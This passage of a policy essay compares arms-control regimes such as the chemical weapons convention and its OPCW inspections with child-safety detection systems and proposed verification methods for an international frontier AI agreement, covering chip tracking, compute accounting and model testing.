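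As happened in 2011, states that already have a strict treaty may block weaker rules that the major powers would accept. The instrument due in 2028 might be a set of such rules. If it contained real limits that Russia and the United States intended to follow, it could protect more civilians than a ban they ignored. If it only restated existing law, as most of September's text does, supporters of a treaty would lose little by leaving the talks. They could wait for a draft before deciding, but waiting until 2028 would give armies two more years to build their plans around the weapons.

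### When the absence of major powers would be fatal

A landmine treaty can succeed even if only some countries join, because each mine a member gives up is one fewer to step on. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 countries each lay the same number of mines, and 80 of them join a ban and keep it. The number of new mines falls by 80%, even if the other 20 countries change nothing.

Suppose three countries each have a 5% chance of causing a global disaster because their developers lose control of a powerful AI model. The chance of at least one disaster is about 14%. If one of these countries joins a treaty that removes its own risk, the chance falls to just under 10%. If 80 countries without such developers join instead, it stays at about 14%.

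| AI harm | What willing states could do alone | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Share evidence, prosecute offenders and ban abusive apps | Foreign websites and downloadable models |
| Autonomous weapons | Limit their own armies and exports | Use by the states that stay out |
| AI help with biological weapons | Test models at home and screen orders for DNA | Capable models from other countries |
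| Loss of control over frontier AI | Restrict access to their markets and chip-making supplies | Most of the leading developers |

A coalition could do a lot about child abuse images without the United States or China. American companies hold much of the evidence, but the United States already prosecutes these crimes and shares evidence under other agreements. Members could rescue children and convict offenders at home even if China didn't join.

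Autonomous weapons are an intermediate case. A ban without the major powers could protect people from its members' weapons and perhaps slow the trade in such weapons, but it would do little in a war between Russia and a neighbor or between the United States and China.

A treaty on AI and biological weapons that relied on controlling models would be nearly useless if either the United States or China stayed out. A terrorist needs only one capable model that anyone can download, from any country. The coalition could still make the physical steps of building a weapon harder, for example by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check their customers.

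A coalition without the United States and China would have little frontier AI to regulate directly. Its best hope would be to control something the leading developers need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies important chip-making materials and equipment. Both countries signed the Paris Call. But ASML's machines depend on American components, and the Dutch have so far restricted sales of the machines to China largely at American urging. Using the same controls to make the United States accept a treaty would be a far greater step, and neither country has shown any sign of wanting to do so.

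## Do narrow treaties build inspection capacity? The chemical weapons record

Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the United States, Russia and China as parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent agency in The Hague, sends inspectors to their military sites and chemical factories. The convention is therefore the single-weapon treaty most likely to have built verification capacity that a broader agreement could use.

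### How the inspection system works

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they own. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and keeps no more than that purpose requires. A government therefore cannot evade the ban by inventing a new toxic chemical.

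Inspectors can't visit every building that contains something toxic, so the negotiators also drew up three lists of chemicals, called schedules. These rank the chemicals roughly by their relevance to warfare and their commercial use (UK government, 2016). A plant's duties depend on which schedule its chemical is on and how much of it the plant handles in a year.

| Category | Example | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
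|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agent | Almost any amount | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 3 declaration figure is from the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). The inspection figures match those in *Thresholds*, from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

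Governments that own chemical weapons must declare them and the factories that made them. OPCW inspectors check the declared quantities and watch the destruction.

The last part of the system is the challenge inspection, which any party can demand at any site in another party's territory, even an undeclared one. Under the treaty, governments should first try to settle their doubts by asking questions, which the other side must answer within ten days, but they can demand an inspection without doing so. The inspected party cannot refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request only if 31 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected party can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons and has up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the site.

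### A factory that makes thiodiglycol

Companies use thiodiglycol in textile printing, inks, dyes, cosmetics and plastics, according to OPCW's *A Selection of Generally Used or Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2005). It is also an ingredient of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs. In 1989 Alcolac, a Baltimore company, pleaded guilty to breaking American export law over thiodiglycol that went to Iran.

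The treaty's rules on thiodiglycol appear in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists. They set the declaration threshold at more than one tonne and the inspection threshold at more than ten. Both apply if a plant exceeded the amount in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next one. Suppose a factory that makes ink solvent has the following output:

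| Year | Thiodiglycol made | Must it declare? | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.8 tonnes | Only its plans for 2028 | No |
| 2028 | 4 tonnes | Yes | Once it plans to exceed 10 tonnes in 2029 |
| 2029 | 12 tonnes | Yes | Yes |
| 2030 to 2032 | 6 tonnes a year | Yes | Yes, because of 2029 |
| 2033 | 6 tonnes | Yes | No |

The three-year rule prevents the owner from escaping inspection by cutting production just after a busy year.

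The factory's government must send the OPCW the factory's plans for 2029 by early November 2028, and a report on what the factory made by the end of March 2030. If the factory decides during the year to make more, the government must declare the change at least five days before the extra work begins. The declarations give the factory's owner, address, building, production capacity and amounts, and whether its buyers are manufacturers, traders or foreign customers. Other governments can ask the OPCW for the factory's name, address and chemicals, but they have no right under this rule to its capacity or production figures. After the treaty's first three years, the factory can sell thiodiglycol only to customers in member countries.

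The OPCW must first visit the factory within a year of it declaring that it has crossed the inspection threshold, and it gives at least 48 hours' notice. The inspectors have up to 96 hours on site unless the government agrees to more. They check that the factory has made no Schedule 1 chemical such as mustard agent, that its output matches its declaration, and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to a weapons program. If the records showed 12 tonnes made in 2029, nine sold to ink makers and two in storage, the inspectors would want to know what happened to the other tonne. They could examine the pipes, storage tanks and waste treatment, and compare what they find with the invoices.

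The OPCW and the government then agree on detailed rules for later visits, normally within 90 days. The factory can receive at most two routine inspections in a calendar year.

The system works best against production on a military scale. In 1995, two years before the treaty took effect, the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway with a few kilograms of sarin. A group like that would not declare its laboratory, and its ingredients might not appear in any factory's declaration. The police would have to catch it, and they would need national laws that let them act. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) counts 62 parties with no such legislation or only part of it.

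### How much existed before the treaty

Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva from 1980 to 1992, after deciding a decade earlier to handle chemical and biological weapons in separate talks. Much of the technical work took place during the negotiations.

In 1984, UN experts investigated Iranian complaints of Iraqi chemical attacks and collected samples. Swiss and Swedish laboratories found mustard agent in them. Finland had been developing methods for identifying chemical weapons since the early 1970s. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at their own factories and military sites, partly to see whether inspectors could do their job without learning trade secrets. Chemical companies helped with the trials and advised the negotiators because the resulting rules would affect them. In September 1989, company representatives met officials from more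 than 60 countries in Canberra and backed a chemical weapons treaty.

The two countries with the largest stockpiles also started to exchange information. In October 1987, the Soviet Union invited foreign diplomats to see its chemical munitions at Shikhany. American and Soviet ministers met in Wyoming in September 1989 and agreed to exchange data on their stocks and visit each other's sites. They traded the first figures that December. In June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and destroy most of their weapons under mutual inspection. That agreement never took effect, but each government had already learned roughly how much the other had, and a second, more detailed exchange followed in 1994.

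UN inspectors in Iraq gained practical experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when they supervised the destruction of about 480,000 liters of chemical agents. Between the treaty's signing in January 1993 and its entry into force in April 1997, a preparatory commission in The Hague wrote manuals, bought equipment and trained the first inspectors. The OPCW began inspecting within weeks of its creation.

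Most of the methods are older than the treaty. The treaty added a right to enter factories in every member country, a permanent staff, yearly data on thousands of plants, and regular testing of the laboratories. Before 1997, governments had invited inspectors in or, in Iraq's case, admitted them after losing a war.

This makes it hard to measure how much the treaty contributed. Governments probably would not have run so many trial inspections without a treaty in prospect, so some of the earlier work also resulted from the negotiations. But the US-Soviet exchanges owed a lot to the end of the Cold War. The history supports the idea that governments can build inspection methods while they negotiate more than the idea that they must finish a narrow treaty first.

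### What the inspectors have done

The convention had 87 parties when it took effect and 193 in December 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not parties. Parties declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The United States destroyed the last of these stockpiles in July 2023.

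NACWC reports that inspectors made 2,053 visits to 46 destruction plants and spent 236,150 working days there. Fourteen countries declared 97 production facilities. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

Destroying the weapons took far longer than planned. The treaty gave owners ten years, with a possible extension of five, so the final deadline was in 2012. Former OPCW head Uzumcu (2024) recalls that the treaty allowed no further extension. After fierce debates, the parties let the United States and Russia continue past the deadline if they gave more information about their progress. The parties were sensible not to call the two countries violators, but the two largest owners of chemical weapons had still missed a binding deadline without penalty.

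The figure for declared stockpiles also leaves out weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). China complained in November that Japan had missed its deadlines (Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026)).

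The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Forty-nine were at Schedule 2 plants like the thiodiglycol factory, and 130 were at plants that make unlisted chemicals. The parties had set an annual target of 241, but the OPCW cut back during the pandemic and does not plan to return to that number until 2027. About 5,000 plants worldwide are open to inspection, so at the 2025 rate it would take 25 years to visit each one once, though inspectors visit riskier plants more often. The OPCW planned only six missions with sampling and chemical analysis for 2025, so at most plants the inspectors relied mainly on records and what they could see.

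### What Syria hid

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships had removed by June 2014, during the civil war.

But Assad had kept some weapons back. His forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine in Douma in 2018 (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The OPCW checked Syria's declaration and, from 2014 on, recorded 26 gaps and contradictions in it. Assad's officials amended the declaration more than a dozen times without resolving most of them.

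Inspectors found the proof only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in. In May 2026 they discovered dozens of bombs and rockets at undeclared sites. Some were the same types used in Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Assad had declared 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026), but the OPCW now thinks more than 100 may have been involved in the program. By August its teams had verified the destruction of 42 bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

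Even a friendly government can lose track of evidence. In January 2026, inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 cylinders they had asked Syria to leave in place. Officials told them someone had taken the cylinders away on December 24 and apparently destroyed them at a scrapyard. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts his country will ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

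#### Who was to blame?

At first, the OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. The UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team in 2015 to identify the attackers. The team blamed Assad's forces for several attacks and Islamic State for others, and Russia vetoed renewing the team's mandate in November 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the agency assign blame itself. Russia and Syria argued that the treaty gave it no such power.

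The attack on Douma led to the most bitter dispute. The fact-finding mission concluded in 2019 that the attackers had probably used chlorine. Two former OPCW staff members disagreed, and leaked documents showed that staff had argued about how gas cylinders had reached the buildings. An OPCW inquiry found that neither man had seen all the evidence. In 2023 the new investigation team blamed the Syrian air force for the attack, which killed 43 people. By then, Russia and Syria had spent years using the leaks to make accusations, partly because outsiders could not see much of the confidential evidence.

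Assad never let the investigation team into Syria. It worked from interviews, samples, satellite images and documents until February 2025, when one of its members accompanied the OPCW's head to Damascus. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The finding is useful to prosecutors and historians, but it came more than nine years after the attack and more than a year after Assad lost power.

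### Poisonings and unused inspections

In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after exposure to the poison in a discarded perfume bottle. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

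Novichoks were not on the schedules, although the general ban already covered them. The parties added them to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. Two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not itself listed. Routine inspections need schedules, but a skilled chemist can get around them by making an agent that is not listed.

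Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin carried by some South American frogs, in samples from his body. Epibatidine was not on the schedules either. The OPCW's head replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone, natural or synthetic, counts as using a chemical weapon.

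No government requested a challenge inspection in any of these cases, or in any other during the treaty's first 28 years. After Navalny's first poisoning, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia and got no satisfactory answer. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, has urged the United States to give Russia 90 days to show compliance or lose its voting rights (Stricker, 2025), a step that would punish Russia without sending inspectors to look for weapons.

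A government that requests an inspection might have to reveal intelligence to explain where inspectors should look, and the target might demand an inspection in return. Governments also worry that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site is illegal, and inspectors find proof at 60% of illegal sites. After an empty search, the government should still be about 62% sure, but the accused country would announce that inspectors had cleared it.

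The threat of an inspection might have deterred some cheating without anyone knowing, but it did not deter Assad. The longer governments leave the procedure unused, the more a request for an inspection looks like an extraordinary accusation rather than a normal way to settle a doubt.

### What others have reused

The OPCW's expertise has been useful outside the treaty, mostly in cases involving chemical weapons. In August 2013, before Syria joined the convention, OPCW specialists worked under UN authority on the team that confirmed the use of sarin in Ghouta. The OPCW and the UN then ran a joint mission to remove Syria's declared weapons, and the OPCW later shared evidence with a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors.

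The laboratories the OPCW relies on could help investigate suspected breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, as well as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW regularly sends test samples to laboratories around the world and relies only on those that identify them correctly. It recently tried the same approach with toxins from living things, some of which fall under both treaties. Twenty-eight laboratories in 21 countries took part in the first trial, and 23 got the top score.

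This was a real transfer of skills, but a limited one. A toxin such as ricin is already on Schedule 1, and a chemist can identify it with familiar equipment. The thresholds, declaration forms and databases of chemical signatures are no use for checking most other weapons. No later treaty has taken over the OPCW's staff or its right to enter factories. By the tests set out earlier, the convention partly succeeded in building verification capacity but did little to bring about a broader agreement.

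The OPCW has begun to study AI. A group of its scientific advisers spent 2025 looking at subjects such as automated laboratories and software that predicts a molecule's properties, and the agency proposed a post for AI and data science in its latest budget. The advisers could help governments judge whether a model makes chemical weapons easier to produce. But an AI company that handles no relevant chemicals has nothing to declare under the convention, and OPCW inspectors have no routine right to examine its models.

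Inspection capacity also does not last without money. In October 2025, late payments from members forced the OPCW to use up its reserve fund, which covers at most about five weeks of work. A year later, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, just as the work in Syria was making progress.

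### Was political will the real limit?

Defenders of the OPCW can reply that governments, rather than its scientists, failed to do their job. The agency reported for a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and its laboratories identified the poisons used in Syria and Salisbury. But CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World* argues that Russia protected Assad from accountability and tried to discredit the OPCW. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights only in April 2021, nearly eight years after the Ghouta attack.

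The record mostly supports this reply. The inspectors who found the bombs in 2026 had the help of a government that showed them where to look and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. They had no great technical advantage over the inspectors who had doubted Assad's declaration in 2014. The OPCW's voting rules were not the obstacle either, since two-thirds of the members can take a decision over Russia's objections. Russia had a veto only in the Security Council, which would have had to approve any sanctions binding every country.

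Still, inspectors failed to find dozens of munitions for more than ten years, and better relations among the major powers alone would not have revealed where Assad had hidden them. The negotiators also left some gaps on purpose. Governments must declare the riot control agents they hold for police use, but the OPCW does not routinely inspect these stocks. Soldiers may not use such agents in war. Three times in 2024 and 2025, the OPCW reported finding one of them, CS gas, in samples Ukraine had collected near the front line. Ukraine had asked it only to identify the chemical, so the reports did not establish who had used it.

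The OPCW's head cannot open an investigation without a request, even if the evidence looks serious. In 2025, Chad, Benin and Mauritania asked Sudan to answer allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. By March 2026, the OPCW had received no request it considered detailed enough to act on, and it told its members that it had no authority to start an investigation by itself. Negotiators who want inspectors to investigate even when every government would rather wait have to put that power in the treaty, and governments with something to hide will be reluctant to agree.

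## What child-safety systems check and what frontier AI agreements would need

The system for finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online developed mostly from national laws, charities and companies that search their own servers, rather than from a treaty like the one that lets chemical inspectors enter factories. A treaty on AI and children would build on this system. Whether that treaty could also help governments check an agreement on frontier AI depends on what the system can detect and whose activity it monitors.

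### From an upload to a police report

Suppose a man in Spain uploads an abuse image to an American photo-sharing service. The image has circulated for years, and the service identifies it by hash matching. The best-known matching program is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. It shrinks a picture to a standard size, removes the color, divides the picture into a grid and measures how the brightness changes in each square. The resulting numbers form a hash, which the service compares with the hashes of known abuse images. Resizing the picture or adjusting its colors barely changes the numbers, so the match still works. Because the service compares only hashes, it doesn't have to keep a collection of illegal images.

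Once the company knows about the image, American law requires it to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, has run since 1998. The law does not require the company to search for such images. NCMEC works out where the user probably is and sends the report to police there. Spanish police can then ask for the subscriber's name, search the man's home and find out whether he is abusing a child himself.

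The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. About 77% of all reports concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC partners with police in 170 countries and territories, and Interpol passes reports to some countries with which NCMEC has no direct connection.

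Hotlines instead take reports from people who come across abuse images on websites. INHOPE is a network of 50 hotlines on six continents. If a person in France reports a page on a Dutch server, the French hotline can alert the Dutch one, which contacts the police and the company that hosts the page. INHOPE's British member, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), also searches for abuse images itself. In 2025 it confirmed 311,610 reports as containing or linking to CSAM, 7% more than in 2024, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

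Companies also warn one another, because an offender banned from one service can open an account on another. Through Lantern, a program that the industry group Tech Coalition launched in 2023, they share "signals" such as usernames, email addresses and hashes. In a pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared links it had found, which Meta used to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages.

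All of this depends on a small number of companies. More than 2,000 have registered with the CyberTipline, but only about 300 sent a report in 2025, and five of those sent over three-quarters of all reports. NCMEC's list of 12.1 million hashes is used by just 78 companies. A company that sends no reports may have no abuse images on its service, or it may not be checking for them.

### Why the yearly totals are hard to compare

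CyberTipline reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but much of the drop came from a change in counting. NCMEC began letting companies bundle many reports about one viral image into a single report, and it estimated that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. Meta also began encrypting Messenger by default in December 2023, so it could see less of what users sent.

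Other changes raised the number of reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended American companies' duty to report CSAM to cover child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 and reports of enticement by 158%. NCMEC thinks the new duty is leading companies to report crimes they had not reported before, so the increases are weak evidence of how fast the crimes themselves are growing.

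AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. These figures need even more careful interpretation because most of the 2025 increase came from one company.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports of suspected CSAM in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Other reports of CSAM in training data | 12,000 |
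| Users who used AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to make CSAM | 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 |

Amazon's reports contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim. Without them, AI-related reports would have grown about five- or sixfold in 2025 instead of 22-fold, and the CyberTipline's total would have fallen slightly, from 20.5 million to 20.2 million.

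The growth in AI-made images is still real. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet reports this as a 26,385% rise, which implies 13 videos the year before. The IWF also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Companies often don't notice, or don't mention, that an image came from AI. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. Police need to know which images are AI-generated, because they may otherwise spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist.

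### New images and wrong flags

Hash matching can find only copies of images that someone has already identified. British border officers can check a traveler's phone against a police database in about 15 seconds, but the scan would miss pictures of a child whose abuse the police had never seen. Image generators make this problem much worse, because an offender can produce a thousand new pictures and share each of them once.

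Matching still helps in some AI cases. In the 145,000 reports about abuse files that users altered or otherwise used with AI, the user had supplied an existing file, which a company can recognize when it is uploaded if it is already on a list. But these are also the cases companies are best able to detect, and nobody reports what people do with downloaded models at home.

To find new images, a company needs a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples and estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse. Even an accurate classifier makes a great many mistakes when it examines enough pictures. Suppose that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images and a messaging service runs it on one billion of them:

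1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 wrong flags.

Suppose the same traffic also contains 10,000 new abuse images, and the classifier catches 90% of them. The service would have 9,000 correct flags among more than a million, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If each reviewer checked 1,000 images per day, the service would need about a thousand reviewers to check one day's flags, and many of the images would be private family photographs. The service could review an account only after several flags, but it would then miss people who send only one image.

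The same error rate does less harm inside an image generator. If the developer runs the classifier on each picture before showing it to the user, a false positive means the user has to try a different prompt. The developer doesn't have to report anyone to the police because of a single flag. A treaty could therefore require more of AI companies than of messaging services without causing as many false accusations.

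### Scanning encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company carrying it sees scrambled data, so hash matching and classifiers don't work on its servers. The phone could instead check a picture before encrypting it. In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments*, the IWF favors a version of this called upload prevention, arguing that it can stop known abuse images from spreading while protecting privacy.

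In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare each photo's hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images before uploading the photo to Apple's cloud storage. Apple's staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had made harmless pictures with the same hash as a different picture. Critics also warned that a government could make Apple add political images to the list, and users would have no way to know. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

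Checking images against a short list of confirmed ones is much less intrusive than having a person read messages, and NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before its hash goes on the list. But the phone would compare pictures with whatever list it received, so the safeguard depends on who controls the list. A global treaty would need a way to settle who does that works even in countries where the police also look for dissidents.

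#### The EU negotiations

The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Opponents call it Chat Control. More than four years later, negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. They are still arguing over the scanning of unencrypted messages, which companies can do voluntarily, and haven't settled whether companies may look for new abuse images and grooming as well as known abuse images.

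The European Parliament wants companies to scan only specific targets, and only with a judge's approval. The Commission and the member governments disagree, and Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that they were apparently considering ways to get around Parliament's negotiating team. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators were supposed to finish on December 8, but on December 2 they still disagreed on important points, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

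In the meantime, companies rely on a temporary law. The previous one expired on April 3, 2026, and the EU did not adopt a replacement until July. The replacement lasts until April 3, 2028, according to the anoni.net digest and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). For more than three months between the two laws, companies in a market of about 450 million people lacked the legal basis they had used to look for abuse images, even though every government involved wanted to protect children.

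### When testing a model is a crime

A company can test whether its image generator can make CSAM by prompting it to do so, but in Britain that could be a crime. The law prohibits making an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one, so a tester who gets past a model's safeguards may have committed an offense. David Hanson, a Home Office minister, explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to serious legal risk. He adds that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

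Testers can use indirect methods, such as hash matching to look for abuse images in the training data. They can also check whether a model produces sexual images of adults and, separately, ordinary pictures of children, since a model that does both can probably combine them. But these tests cannot show how well the finished product resists a determined offender.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides for authorized testing by letting a minister make regulations that give approved testers a defense against prosecution. The regulations can attach conditions to the approval, make it an offense to break them, and allow the approval to be withdrawn. The provisions cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults as well as CSAM. Ministers will be able to approve both AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse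 images at source*.

The testing provisions took effect on June 29, 2026, but a tester faces the same legal risk as before until two more steps are complete. Parliament has to approve the regulations in draft, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains, and a minister then has to authorize each tester.

The act also leaves testing optional, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do has no duty under these provisions to allow it. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, some campaigners thought it did not go far enough (BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*).

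A treaty could be useful because one country's permission to test does not apply in another. Suppose an approved tester in London gets an American company's model to produce an abuse image on a server in Virginia. The British defense would not protect the company from American law, and might not protect the tester. Governments could agree to recognize one another's authorized testers and to treat the images as evidence that the testers must secure or destroy.

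### What a frontier AI agreement would have to check

Suppose the United States and China agreed to require approval for training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Each government would want to know that the other had described its declared training runs accurately and had no undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine both problems for activities that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own.

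| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What programs the chips ran | Some features were common, but not secure enough against a hostile government |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data passing between them fits the declared work | Engineers still had to design and test suitable devices |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the chips did more work than the owner declared | The analysis had unsolved technical problems |
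| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effect |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Simple, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centers and secret projects | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

The three layers that depend on people could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

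#### Finding the chips

Governments would first need to know where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, because few companies can make advanced chips and a data center may be easy to disguise. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared building and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

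A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, however, and anyone who extracted that key could answer from one place while the chip worked in another.

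#### Accounting for what they did

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting," in which a data center records all its work and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The records would have to be nearly complete. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would take

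10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours.

The forbidden run would use only 0.8% of the data center's 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so an inspector who could account for 99% of those hours still couldn't rule it out.

An inspector also has to check that the records are true by repeating some of the work and comparing the results. A small sample can be enough. If an owner had falsified 1% of the entries, an inspector who repeated the work for 300 entries chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. But repeating the work means handling the company's code and data, so the inspector would have to use computers that both governments trusted to keep secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult.

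They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Another idea is a sealed device beside each chip that monitors the chip's activity and disables the chip if someone tampers with the seal. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

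#### Testing the right model

If a government agrees to have a model tested, the testers need to know that it is the same model the company uses. They can check this with a cryptographic hash. Unlike PhotoDNA's hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly, a cryptographic hash changes completely if even one number in the model is different. A company could publish the hash without revealing the model, and testers could compare it with the hash of the copy being tested. Special chips can run the test so that the testers never see the model and the company never sees the questions, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-funded government. The tests themselves are still crude, so even a correct result may not resolve the concern that prompted the test.

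#### Access in place of technology

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but pointed out that physical access can often replace technology. Governments willing to admit inspectors could therefore start with fairly simple methods. An engineering breakthrough would most help governments that trust each other too little to allow inspections, because they need devices that are not ready yet.

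Neither the audits in the White House accord nor the common evaluation framework in the Paris Call gives inspectors from a rival country a way to count chips or look for secret training runs.

### Different people to watch

| | Child-safety systems | A frontier AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What is checked | Files, messages, accounts and sometimes image generators | Chips, training runs and models |
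| Who is checked | Mostly users, by companies and police | Developers and governments, by other governments |
| Access needed | A company's own servers, and legal orders for account records | Data centers, chip records, staff and sometimes models |
| Incentive to cheat | Strong for offenders; companies may avoid looking because it costs money | Strong for any government that expects a military or economic lead |

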